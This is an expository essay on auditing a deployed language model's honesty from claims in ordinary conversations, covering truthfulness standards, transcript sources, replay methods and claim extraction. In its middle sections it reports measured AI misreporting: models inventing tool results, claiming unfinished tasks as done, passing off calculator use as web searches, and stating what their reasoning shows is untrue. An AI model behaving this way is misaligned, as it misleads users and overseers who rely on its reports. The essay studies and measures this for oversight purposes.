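# Auditing a deployed AI model's honesty from the claims in its ordinary conversations

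## What such an audit measures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. It has learned from a large body of human writing which pieces tend to follow which. The model is deployed once a company lets people use it, either in a chat product such as ChatGPT or inside other software. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation between a user and the model. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and sometimes the model's tool calls, such as searching the web, opening files, or running commands.

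The replies contain many claims, meaning statements that the model presents as true and that could turn out true or false. Often these are implicit claims, which the model makes in passing, in an output whose purpose is not to answer a factual question. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user asked for a mock lawsuit over a punch in an Ontario park, and the draft cited a "Torture Act" that does not exist. In another, a user asked for a better freelancer profile, and the reply included assertions about what various sales tools can do. Only 33.5% of the requests in the sample asked for information outright, but by the researchers' most inclusive count, 76.4% of the conversations contained at least one claim worth checking against an outside source (their most cautious count gave 18%).

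An audit of this kind would collect claims from transcripts of ordinary conversations, check which are true, and record how truthful the model is, without asking it any test questions. This is appealing partly because these are the claims people rely on, and presumably the ones they are least likely to look up. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort real conversations from tests, labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and standard benchmarks as tests almost 100% of the time. Those benchmarks were mostly synthetic, so the gap would probably be smaller with more realistic tests.

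### An invented example

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for help with a grant application. While helping, the assistant writes that the fund began in 2019, that it pays up to $10,000, that decisions usually take six weeks, that the user will likely hear by the end of March, and that the assistant has checked the fund's page. These are five implicit claims, each of a different kind.

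| What the assistant writes | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fund began in 2019 | A fixed fact | Any reliable record, consulted at any time |
| It pays up to $10,000 | A fact that changes | The fund's terms on the day of the conversation |
| Decisions usually take six weeks | A hedged generality | A run of past decisions, and a ruling on what "usually" means |
| The user will likely hear by the end of March | A prediction with a private outcome | The user's inbox |
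| It has checked the fund's page | A report of the model's own action | The tool calls in the transcript |

Anyone with a search engine could verify the founding date. They couldn't verify the prediction, because the answer will arrive in somebody's private email weeks after the transcript ends. A complete transcript would show whether the claim to have checked the page is true, but a web search would not.

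### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A false claim about the fund could be a lie or a mistake, and the audit needs words for the difference. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, supply most of them. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
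- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs makes only true claims. So if a system makes a false claim, either it held a false belief or it said something it did not believe. An auditor cannot tell which from the false claim alone.

"Belief" is an awkward word for a program. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on what it means for an AI system to believe something. They suggest only that a good account would ascribe beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. For an audit, it is enough to call a model honest when its statements agree with what it represents as true, or with what it has done. Including what it has done matters because a transcript can show this directly, while auditors have to infer what the model represents as true.

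Suppose the fund raised its ceiling from $10,000 to $15,000 last month, but all the information available to the model gives the old figure. If the model writes $10,000, its claim is honest but untruthful. Now suppose the model internally represents the founding year as 2017 but writes 2019, because that is the year in the user's notes and users like agreement. If the fund did begin in 2019, the claim is truthful but dishonest, and a fact-checker would not flag it.

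A model is calibrated if its expressed confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely turn out to be true. A model can state nothing false and still be poorly calibrated. If it attaches "60% sure" to a hundred claims and all of them are true, its confidence is far too low. More troubling, a perfectly calibrated model can still mislead. Evans and colleagues give an example in a footnote, in which a system assigns 90% confidence to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. Nine in ten are true, so its calibration is perfect, but it has slightly misled its listeners about the nine and badly misled them about the tenth, which it could have picked on purpose.

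None of this applies to a single claim. A prediction such as "likely by the end of March" can be judged calibrated or uncalibrated only as part of a large set of claims that also say "likely".

### The proposal to hold AI systems to their statements

*Truthful AI* was written in 2021 with GPT-3 in mind, when few people trusted what that model wrote. The paper is concerned with later systems, whose statements would be selected for some purpose, such as closing a sale, with little regard for truth. It calls the resulting falsehoods lies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. It proposes standards for what AI systems may state, upheld by industry or by law, with certification before release and adjudication of complaints afterwards.

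Evans and colleagues choose truthfulness over honesty as the standard, and define it narrowly as avoiding stating falsehoods. They think a broader standard that also covered misleading with true statements would be too vague to enforce. They give three reasons not to rely on honesty. First, checking it requires reading a system's beliefs, and a developer who wanted to get away with lies could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. Second, in a system with many AI components, the one that speaks may believe a falsehood that others could have corrected, like a company spokesperson whose colleagues have withheld information. Third, training that rewards both honesty and stating some convenient falsehood also rewards believing the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion.

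An audit that works from transcripts can hardly tell what a model believes, because transcripts mostly contain only what was said. Its truthfulness score therefore lumps the stale $10,000 figure together with a deliberate lie. Prompted tests, which put prepared questions or scenarios to a model, can try to separate the two. For example, the MASK benchmark compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing is at stake.

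An AI system can't be perfectly truthful, so the proposed standard is to avoid *negligent* falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this at the time. If the fund changed its ceiling an hour before the conversation, the assistant's claim that the ceiling is $10,000 is false but not negligent. The same claim would be negligent if the new figure had been on the fund's page for a year and the assistant had web access.

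Evaluators judge a statement in three stages. They first work out what it asserts, weighting each reading of an ambiguous sentence by how likely a listener is to take it that way. Next they decide how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, including evidence that emerged after the statement was made. Finally, they decide whether the statement was negligent, which Evans and colleagues propose doing by comparing the system with other AI systems in the same position. Their example is a sales assistant that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have given a more truthful answer, even if that answer was "I don't know". They avoid measuring a system against its own abilities, because that would reward companies for deploying weak systems.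 They also acknowledge that the comparison would not reveal a problem if every system in a market had the same incentive to distort the truth.

On questions that nobody can settle, such as the effects of minimum wages, the authors would penalise overconfident statements and allow suitably tentative ones. This is sensible but leaves a lot to the evaluators, who must decide which questions are open. The authors themselves worry that political interests could capture those evaluators.

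The proposal also needs evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system they judge. Its 2021 claim that human experts, given enough time, would outdo AI on almost all questions is now dated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, describes an automated fact-checker that agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the checker had tended to catch more real errors than the humans had.

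To judge a whole system, Evans and colleagues would measure how often it states negligent falsehoods on average and how bad its worst ones are, giving severe cases extra weight. The average is hard to measure. If one input in a thousand produces a negligent falsehood, a test needs thousands of inputs that resemble what real users type. Hired testers might be able to write them for a customer-service bot, but it is doubtful that they could for a general assistant. Real conversations already contain what users type, so Evans and colleagues suggest searching each system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has complained.

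The audit builds on that suggestion. A few hundred conversations seem too few by the paper's arithmetic, but the audit counts claims, and each conversation contains many. Joko and colleagues extracted an average of 10 or 30 claims per conversation, depending on the method, so 300 conversations would yield about 3,000 to 9,000. Claims from the same conversation tend to be true or false together, which makes the effective sample smaller but still usable.

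### The steps, and who has taken them

The auditor obtains transcripts and establishes whose conversations are missing from them. The auditor then extracts the claims, rewrites each so that a reader can understand and check it without the surrounding conversation, and sets aside trivial ones. The auditor checks factual claims against outside sources, based on what was true on the day of the conversation. Once the outcomes of predictions are known, the auditor scores them against the confidence the model expressed. The auditor checks the model's reports of its own actions against its tool calls, and where a claim is false, looks for signs of whether it was dishonest or just wrong. The audit produces an error rate, which is the share of claims (or of whole responses) judged false, and some account of the claims that nobody could settle. The auditor must protect the people in the transcripts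 throughout. Because there are thousands of claims, much of the extracting and judging is done by a grader, a language model that does this work in place of a human, often with web search.

Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of this kind. The closest thing to a full plan is "reliability tracking", which Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes for politicians, pundits and chief executives. It would compile their public statements, sort a sample into facts, predictions and promises, score each against what happened, and add up the scores. Forethought estimates that this would cost anywhere from cents to hundreds of dollars per person, and mentions early prototypes. For AI systems, it proposes a benchmark that would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to a model and check each one.

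Researchers have carried out only parts of such an audit. Joko and colleagues extracted 121,905 claims and labelled which were worth checking, but did not check them. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, judged 800 real replies by hand, from conversations held in 2023, and found a "hallucination" in 31.4%. That figure includes replies that missed the point of the request, such as one that described amphetamine to a user who had asked how to make it, so it is not a rate of falsehood. In 157 of the replies, just under 20%, the main fault was a conflict with the facts. The researchers also left out conversations about stories and code, and so missed many of the conversations that contain implicit claims.

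*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a much smaller check. Of 50 conversations, 12 included responses with factual claims, and 9 of those 12 contained at least one error. In two more, the model made a false claim about itself by offering help with a language-learning task that it then could not give. Twelve conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate, but in two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes, which is a reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence that claims are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an automated pipeline that extracted and checked 466,769 claims, so checking claims at that volume is clearly feasible, though these came from persuasion experiments and not from ordinary use.

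OpenAI has come closest to such an audit. For the GPT-5 card, it had several models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, then ran the automated checker over the claims in their answers. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. OpenAI separately looked for deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. An automated monitor read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's. Together, these exercises measured something like truthfulness and something like honesty on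 realistic traffic, but neither scored predictions.

The 2026 work on simulated deployment is larger in scale but narrower in what it counts. OpenAI used about 1.3 million past conversations, stripped of identifying details. In what it calls deployment simulation, a new model receives the opening of a real conversation and writes the next response. Graders then look for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, including lying about tools. The method would have exposed one new habit before release, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search. That is a false report of the model's own action, the same kind of claim as "I have checked the fund's page". The method would not count a wrong founding date, because its categories cover misbehaviour and disallowed content, not plain factual mistakes. An outsider could not easily repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI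 acknowledges, production data is private and developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do.

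## Where the transcripts come from and whose conversations are missing

An audit can only describe the conversations it draws on, and nobody can draw on all of them. The company that runs a model has the fullest record but rarely shares it. Outsiders have to rely on conversations people agreed to publish, replies a model posted in public, or old conversations they replay with a newer model.

### The developer's own logs

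A developer can store whatever its model writes in its own products, including the tool calls and the chain of thought. Even so, a developer's audit may cover only part of this traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's deployment simulation, list what they left out. They used ChatGPT conversations with models of the GPT-5 series that reason before answering, and only those of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They then removed:

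- temporary chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- traffic through the API, the interface by which other companies build the model into their own software
- traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
- any conversation with a file attached, because their software could not process it

Excluding employees probably helps, since staff like to try things out. The other exclusions are a loss for an audit of claims. If the grant applicant attaches the fund's guidelines and asks whether they qualify, the reply will be full of claims about them that an auditor could check against the attachment, but the conversation isn't in the sample. Coding agents constantly report on their own work (which tests they ran, which files they changed), so excluding Codex removes many claims about the model's actions. People who opt out or open a temporary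 chat are presumably more likely than others to be asking about their health, money or legal troubles. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

Williams and colleagues sample user messages at random, so someone who sends 200 messages a month is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends two. This is the right choice for estimating how often a reply goes wrong, but not for estimating how many users the model has misled.

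### Public corpora

The two best-known public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, both came from free chatbots that researchers put online.

To build *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and demos. Users needed no account, but had to agree that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China, and 53% of the turns were in English. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for creative writing or similar help, and only 6% with a request for factual information. That mix should suit an auditor looking for implicit claims, although much creative writing contains no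 claims at all. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, reports that one cluster of WildChat conversations is devoted to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. More than 10% of WildChat's user turns were marked as toxic by at least one of two automated classifiers, mostly for sexual content.

WildChat is missing people who would not have their conversations published, and people who were content with the official app and never looked for a free alternative. It also has few conversations in which the model used tools. About 76% of the replies came from GPT-3.5. A larger edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in the period. The study used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity, which didn't look like conversation.

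Researchers often narrow the corpus further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with the 478,498 English transcripts in WildChat, dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 from the rest. This is sensible for studying ordinary use, but an error rate from such a sample would not cover users who write in Russian or Chinese, who may well get worse answers.

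*LMSYS-Chat-1M* is less like ordinary use. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected its million conversations between April and August 2023 on a site where visitors could chat with 25 models, often two at a time, and compare them. Users consented by accepting the terms of use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models. People who probe a model often already know the answer or hope to trip it up, whereas the audit concerns claims that people rely on. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, an open model, compared with 7,304 with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2.

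Anyone can download these corpora, but the replies in them come from models that their developers replaced long ago, so an audit of those replies would describe GPT-3.5 or Vicuna. The users' messages remain more useful. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suggested that others could keep the prompts and regenerate the answers with different models, which is roughly what replay does.

### Replies that a model posts in public

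When a deployed model replies to users in public, outsiders can collect its statements without the company handing over its logs. On the social network X, for example, users can tag xAI's chatbot Grok under any post, and its reply appears in the thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, gathered 169,137 prompt-reply pairs from March to May 2025. Most of the prompts were not in English, 38% of the exchanges touched on politics, and 77% of the users had tagged Grok only once.

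More than half of the prompts asked Grok for information or asked it to verify something, so the transcripts are mostly direct answers to factual questions. They contain fewer of the claims Grok would make in passing while writing a cover letter or a business plan, because people rarely ask for that kind of help under a stranger's post. The transcripts include no private conversations with Grok.

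Users also differ from one chatbot to another. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English requests for fact-checks to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answers on X. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. If an auditor found that one bot made more errors than the other, the reason might be that its users asked about different things.

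Public threads also disappear over time. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests for verification that users had sent to Grok in January and February 2026, and tried to retrieve the full threads that August. By then, 11.5% of the questioned posts had been deleted or made private. They recovered Grok's reply to only 75.3% of the requests, but the missing replies don't show that Grok stayed silent, because much of the gap came from their own collection (they never attempted 3,655 requests, and another 3,533 gave ambiguous results). Deletion is the bigger worry because it probably isn't random. People have a good reason to delete a post that Grok has just called false. If many do, the surviving threads contain too few of Grok's "false" verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were correct. An auditor who saves each thread within minutes would lose much less.

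Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues compared some of these Grok replies with three professional fact-checkers' ratings of 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. It is hard to tell from this how often Grok was wrong, because the fact-checkers agreed so little.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

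Replay gets around the problem of old replies by throwing them away. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
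4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The team used 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the method and filed new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

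Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. The correlation is a little less impressive than it sounds because actual rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so a method can score well by telling common behaviours from rare ones. Doubling every forecast would also leave the correlation unchanged. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model, although they were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Replay was more useful where rates had changed, and was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

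Five of the behaviours bear directly on honesty. The figures are for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast from replay | Actual rate | Rate in the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its chain of thought indicates is untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Claiming to have completed a task that it had not | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
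| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Replay correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. But its predicted rate for the calculator trick was 21 times too low, and its predicted rate for fabricated facts was well under half the actual rate. Williams and colleagues say that errors as large as the 21-fold one limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

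To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the replay setup. The setup explained most of the worst misses. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the replay software and what ChatGPT runs, which they have since fixed. Without this problem, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Last month's conversations therefore seem to be a tolerable stand-in for next month's, at least between successive models from one company.

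But Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from filtered traffic with outcomes from traffic they had filtered in the same way, so their results do not validate the exclusions. A forecast could match those outcomes perfectly and still be badly wrong about Enterprise customers.

Replay has other limits as an audit. It produces only one reply per conversation, and no user ever receives it, so an auditor can't see whether the user would have objected or whether the model would then have corrected itself. At the sample sizes OpenAI used, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Replies that depend on tools are harder to replay, because the web page or files may have changed since the original conversation.

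For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses and a third model guess which of two runs was real. At first, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services. These resources are available to a developer but not to an outsider. An outsider who used a crude simulated browser to replay a conversation containing the claim "I have checked the fund's page" would learn little about how often that claim is false in practice.

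### Replaying WildChat

An outsider can still replay conversations from a public corpus. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well this works in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the final reply, and graded the results for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Because they work at OpenAI, they could compare the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

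Rates estimated from WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of about three on average. The correlation between the two was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 in either direction. Williams and colleagues, who compared three of the models, report an average error of 2.44-fold for WildChat and 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat's accuracy was better than Sheahan and Carroll had reason to expect from conversations two or three years old. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

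WildChat does worst on nearly everything an honesty audit would want to count, a serious problem that the average error hides. Sheahan and Carroll single out six behaviours as closest to agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools: fabricated facts, lying about tools, concealed uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, and the calculator trick. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few enormous misses probably account for that figure, because the average error across all eight forms of misalignment, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. WildChat also elicited the calculator trick from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, but an outsider could not tell which estimates were inaccurate.

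Outsiders also have to grade without the chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for misalignment but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

WildChat came from people using OpenAI's models, so it may predict Claude or Gemini less well. Nobody has published a comparison with another company's real traffic. The threefold error applies only to misbehaviour, so the error for the share of false claims could be larger or smaller.

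### Conversations that users flag

Users sometimes report a reply as wrong. These flagged conversations are easy to find and contain many errors, so they are useful for improving a model, but they cannot be used to estimate its error rate.

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. Users flag 2% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 0.1% of the right ones. That makes 100 flags on the 5,000 wrong answers and 95 on the 95,000 right ones, so about half of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

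Knowing that flagged answers are worse than average doesn't help much, because the auditor can't tell by how much. If p is the true error rate, a the share of wrong answers that users flag, and b the share of right answers that they flag, then:

share of flagged answers that are wrong = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

A better model might have an error rate of 1% and more alert users, who flag 10% of the wrong answers and 0.1% of the right ones. They would produce 100 correct flags and 99 mistaken ones. The two models look the same from the flags alone, although one is wrong five times as often as the other. An auditor could calculate p from the flags by measuring a and b, but that requires checking a random sample of the unflagged answers, and combining that sample with the flagged answers already gives the error rate.

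OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new model's reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The card warns that error rates on these conversations are expected to be much higher than in production.

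Flags also depend on users noticing errors. Some evidence suggests that they often don't, but nobody seems to have measured how many they miss. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then look for a cause. Some of the failures they found appeared to be imperceptible to the users. In other cases, users noticed only because of something that happened outside the conversation. One had felt a strong earthquake, and so could tell that the assistant was describing a different one. Another learned that a spreadsheet macro was faulty when it deleted all their data. A user who is given the wrong founding date usually has no such experience to reveal the error. Sheahan's method also starts from unhappy users, so it will tend to miss errors that left the user content. The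 small study of 50 conversations in the previous section included two such users, who preferred the answer with the most mistakes.

Even users who notice an error may not say so. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 people plan trips, meals, gifts and lessons with various chatbots. Participants gave the chatbot no feedback in 72% of the 2,124 conversations, and negative feedback in only about 3%. Their silence doesn't show that they overlooked errors, but an auditor who relies on complaints will miss conversations where users don't report an error, whether or not they noticed it.

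### Comparing models on old errors

A set of flagged conversations might still be a fair way to compare two models, since both are tested on the same ones, but that depends on which model's errors went into the set.

Suppose an old model and a new model answer the same 1,000 questions. Each has a fixed set of 50 that it always gets wrong, and 20 questions are in both sets. Both models have an error rate of 5%. If an auditor builds a test from the old model's 50 failures, the old model's error rate on it is 100% and the new model's is 40%. The new model appears to make less than half as many errors, although it is no more accurate. A test built from the new model's failures would reverse the result.

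The bias shrinks if errors are random. A model that gets a random 5% of its answers wrong would get only two or three wrong if asked the same 50 questions again, about as many as the new model. The bias also shrinks if a third, older model made the flagged errors, because then neither of the models being compared has a special disadvantage. The Astra card says only that the flags came from users of "prior models". If many were complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison favours Astra. The second measure is more vulnerable to this bias, since the model that made a flagged error is the one most likely to repeat it.

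Some evidence suggests that the bias towards newer models in flagged conversations is not strong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by roughly 30% on both the flagged and the fact-heavy conversations, and by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions. If the bias were strong, both models should have improved most on the flagged conversations, and neither did.

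This suggests that Sol's improvement is real and that any bias was small in this case. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said how many of the flags concerned GPT-5.5 Instant, because flags on still older models would not have put it at a disadvantage. None of the three sets is a sample of ordinary use. The fact-heavy set, for instance, probably leaves out many of the letters and plans in which a model makes claims in passing.

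### Correcting for a lopsided sample

An unbalanced sample does no harm if the auditor knows how unbalanced it is. Suppose that each answer i had a known probability πᵢ of entering the sample, and that yᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Survey statisticians then weight each answer by 1/πᵢ:

estimated error rate = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

An answer that had a 1% chance of being selected counts 100 times, because it represents itself and about 99 others that the auditor did not select.

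The first model, for example, gave 100,000 answers, of which 195 were flagged. The auditor checks all 195 flagged answers (π = 1) and a random 1% of the others (π = 0.01). That 1% comes to about 998 answers, of which about 49 will be wrong. The sample then contains 149 wrong answers out of 1,193, so the unweighted estimate is 12.5%. The weighted estimate is (100 + 49 × 100) / (195 + 998 × 100), or 5.0%, which is the true rate.

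Unflagged answers account for all but 100 of the 5,000 weighted errors in that estimate. Their heavy weights also make the estimate unstable, as each additional error among them raises it by a tenth of a percentage point. Oversampling is most useful for rare and serious failures, which a plain random sample would rarely include. Williams and colleagues suggest using it, and then correcting for the bias, to study failures such as a catastrophic one that happens once in ten million conversations.

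The formula requires these probabilities, and for most of the sources above nobody knows them. An auditor can set the chance of drawing an unflagged answer from a log, but not the chance that a person with a given question would find a free chatbot on Hugging Face and agree to publish the conversation, or that someone would delete a post after Grok contradicted it. A common fallback is to adjust for observable traits, for instance by giving coding conversations in WildChat more weight until their share matches current use. This works only if, within each group, the people in the corpus resemble the people outside it, and programmers who tried a free chatbot in 2023 probably differ from those who now give an agent a day's work.

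Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of selection (π = 0), because the sample contains none of their answers. Suppose a developer's audit covers 70% of conversations and finds that 5% of the answers are wrong, and assume for simplicity that every conversation has one answer. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if every answer in the missing 30% were right, to 33.5%, if every one were wrong. The true rate is surely much nearer the low end, but checking another million conversations from the same 70% would not narrow the range.

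## Extracting claims from ordinary text

A fact-checker needs a list of separate statements, and a transcript consists mostly of paragraphs. Extraction turns the paragraphs into the list.

Suppose the grant applicant is writing to the Alder Fund, and the assistant sends a five-sentence reply on 12 February 2026. The table shows each sentence and the claims a good extractor would draw from it.

| Sentence in the reply | Claims to check |
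|---|---|
| I've checked the fund's page. | The assistant checked the Alder Fund's page before sending this reply. |
| It began in 2019 and pays up to $10,000. | The Alder Fund began in 2019. The Alder Fund pays up to $10,000 as of 12 February 2026. |
| Decisions usually take six weeks, so you'll likely hear by the end of March. | The Alder Fund usually takes six weeks to decide. The user will likely hear from the Alder Fund by 31 March 2026. |
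| It's a lovely fit for your project! | None |
| Shall I draft the opening paragraph? | None |

The extractor turns the left column into the right in five steps. It splits the reply into sentences, then selects those that assert something, which removes the compliment and the question. It breaks the remaining sentences into single claims. It then decontextualizes each claim, rewriting it to stand on its own. Here, the extractor replaces "it" with "the Alder Fund" and specifies the year for "the end of March." Finally, it filters for check-worthiness, keeping the claims that are important and uncertain enough to be worth verifying against outside sources.

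People can disagree about which claims pass that filter. The $10,000 ceiling clearly matters to an applicant, but the founding date hardly matters unless it will appear in the application. An extractor that split the text more finely would have added "The Alder Fund has a web page", which isn't worth checking. Splitting can also lose information. The "so" in the third sentence presents the March date as following from the six weeks, but neither claim on the right includes that connection.

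### From FActScore to Claimify

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for checking long answers one small claim at a time. They had models write short biographies and found that a verdict on each sentence was too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short statement that conveys one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 of these on average. An older model, InstructGPT, proposed the atomic facts, and people revised them. The score of a biography is then simple:

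score = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts extracted

Every fact has equal weight, so the score depends on how the extractor divides the text as well as on what the text says.

Biographies suit FActScore's method unusually well, because nearly every sentence states something specific about a named person. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes the problems that arise with other kinds of text. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, which produces claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game" that nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to. It also treats everything in a text as a fact, including opinions and hypothetical examples.

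SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, kept FActScore's extraction prompt and added two steps, one to rewrite vague references and one to drop claims that aren't relevant enough to check. Rewriting the references fixed the pronouns, but Song and colleagues report that the extra steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 and that the relevance check dropped some claims it should have kept. SAFE still extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number". From a text about Longwood House, it produced four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

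VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim describes a single event or state, with enough detail about time and place to identify it. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments, but they had been told to favour the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The method found about two claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in replies to prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and 0.03 in creative stories.

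None of these methods dealt properly with ambiguity. If the assistant writes that the fund supports "rural schools and clinics", "rural" may or may not apply to the clinics. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which adds a step for such sentences. A model predicts whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on one meaning. If they would, Claimify rewrites the sentence with that meaning. If not, it discards the whole sentence, even if part of it was clear. It also puts words inferred from context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see what was added. An auditor who uses Claimify should count the discarded sentences, because a model that writes vaguely will have fewer of its claims checked.

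### Testing an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for extracted claims. Entailment requires every extracted claim to be true if the source text is true. Coverage requires the claims to capture everything verifiable in the text and leave out everything unverifiable. Decontextualization requires each claim to make sense on its own.

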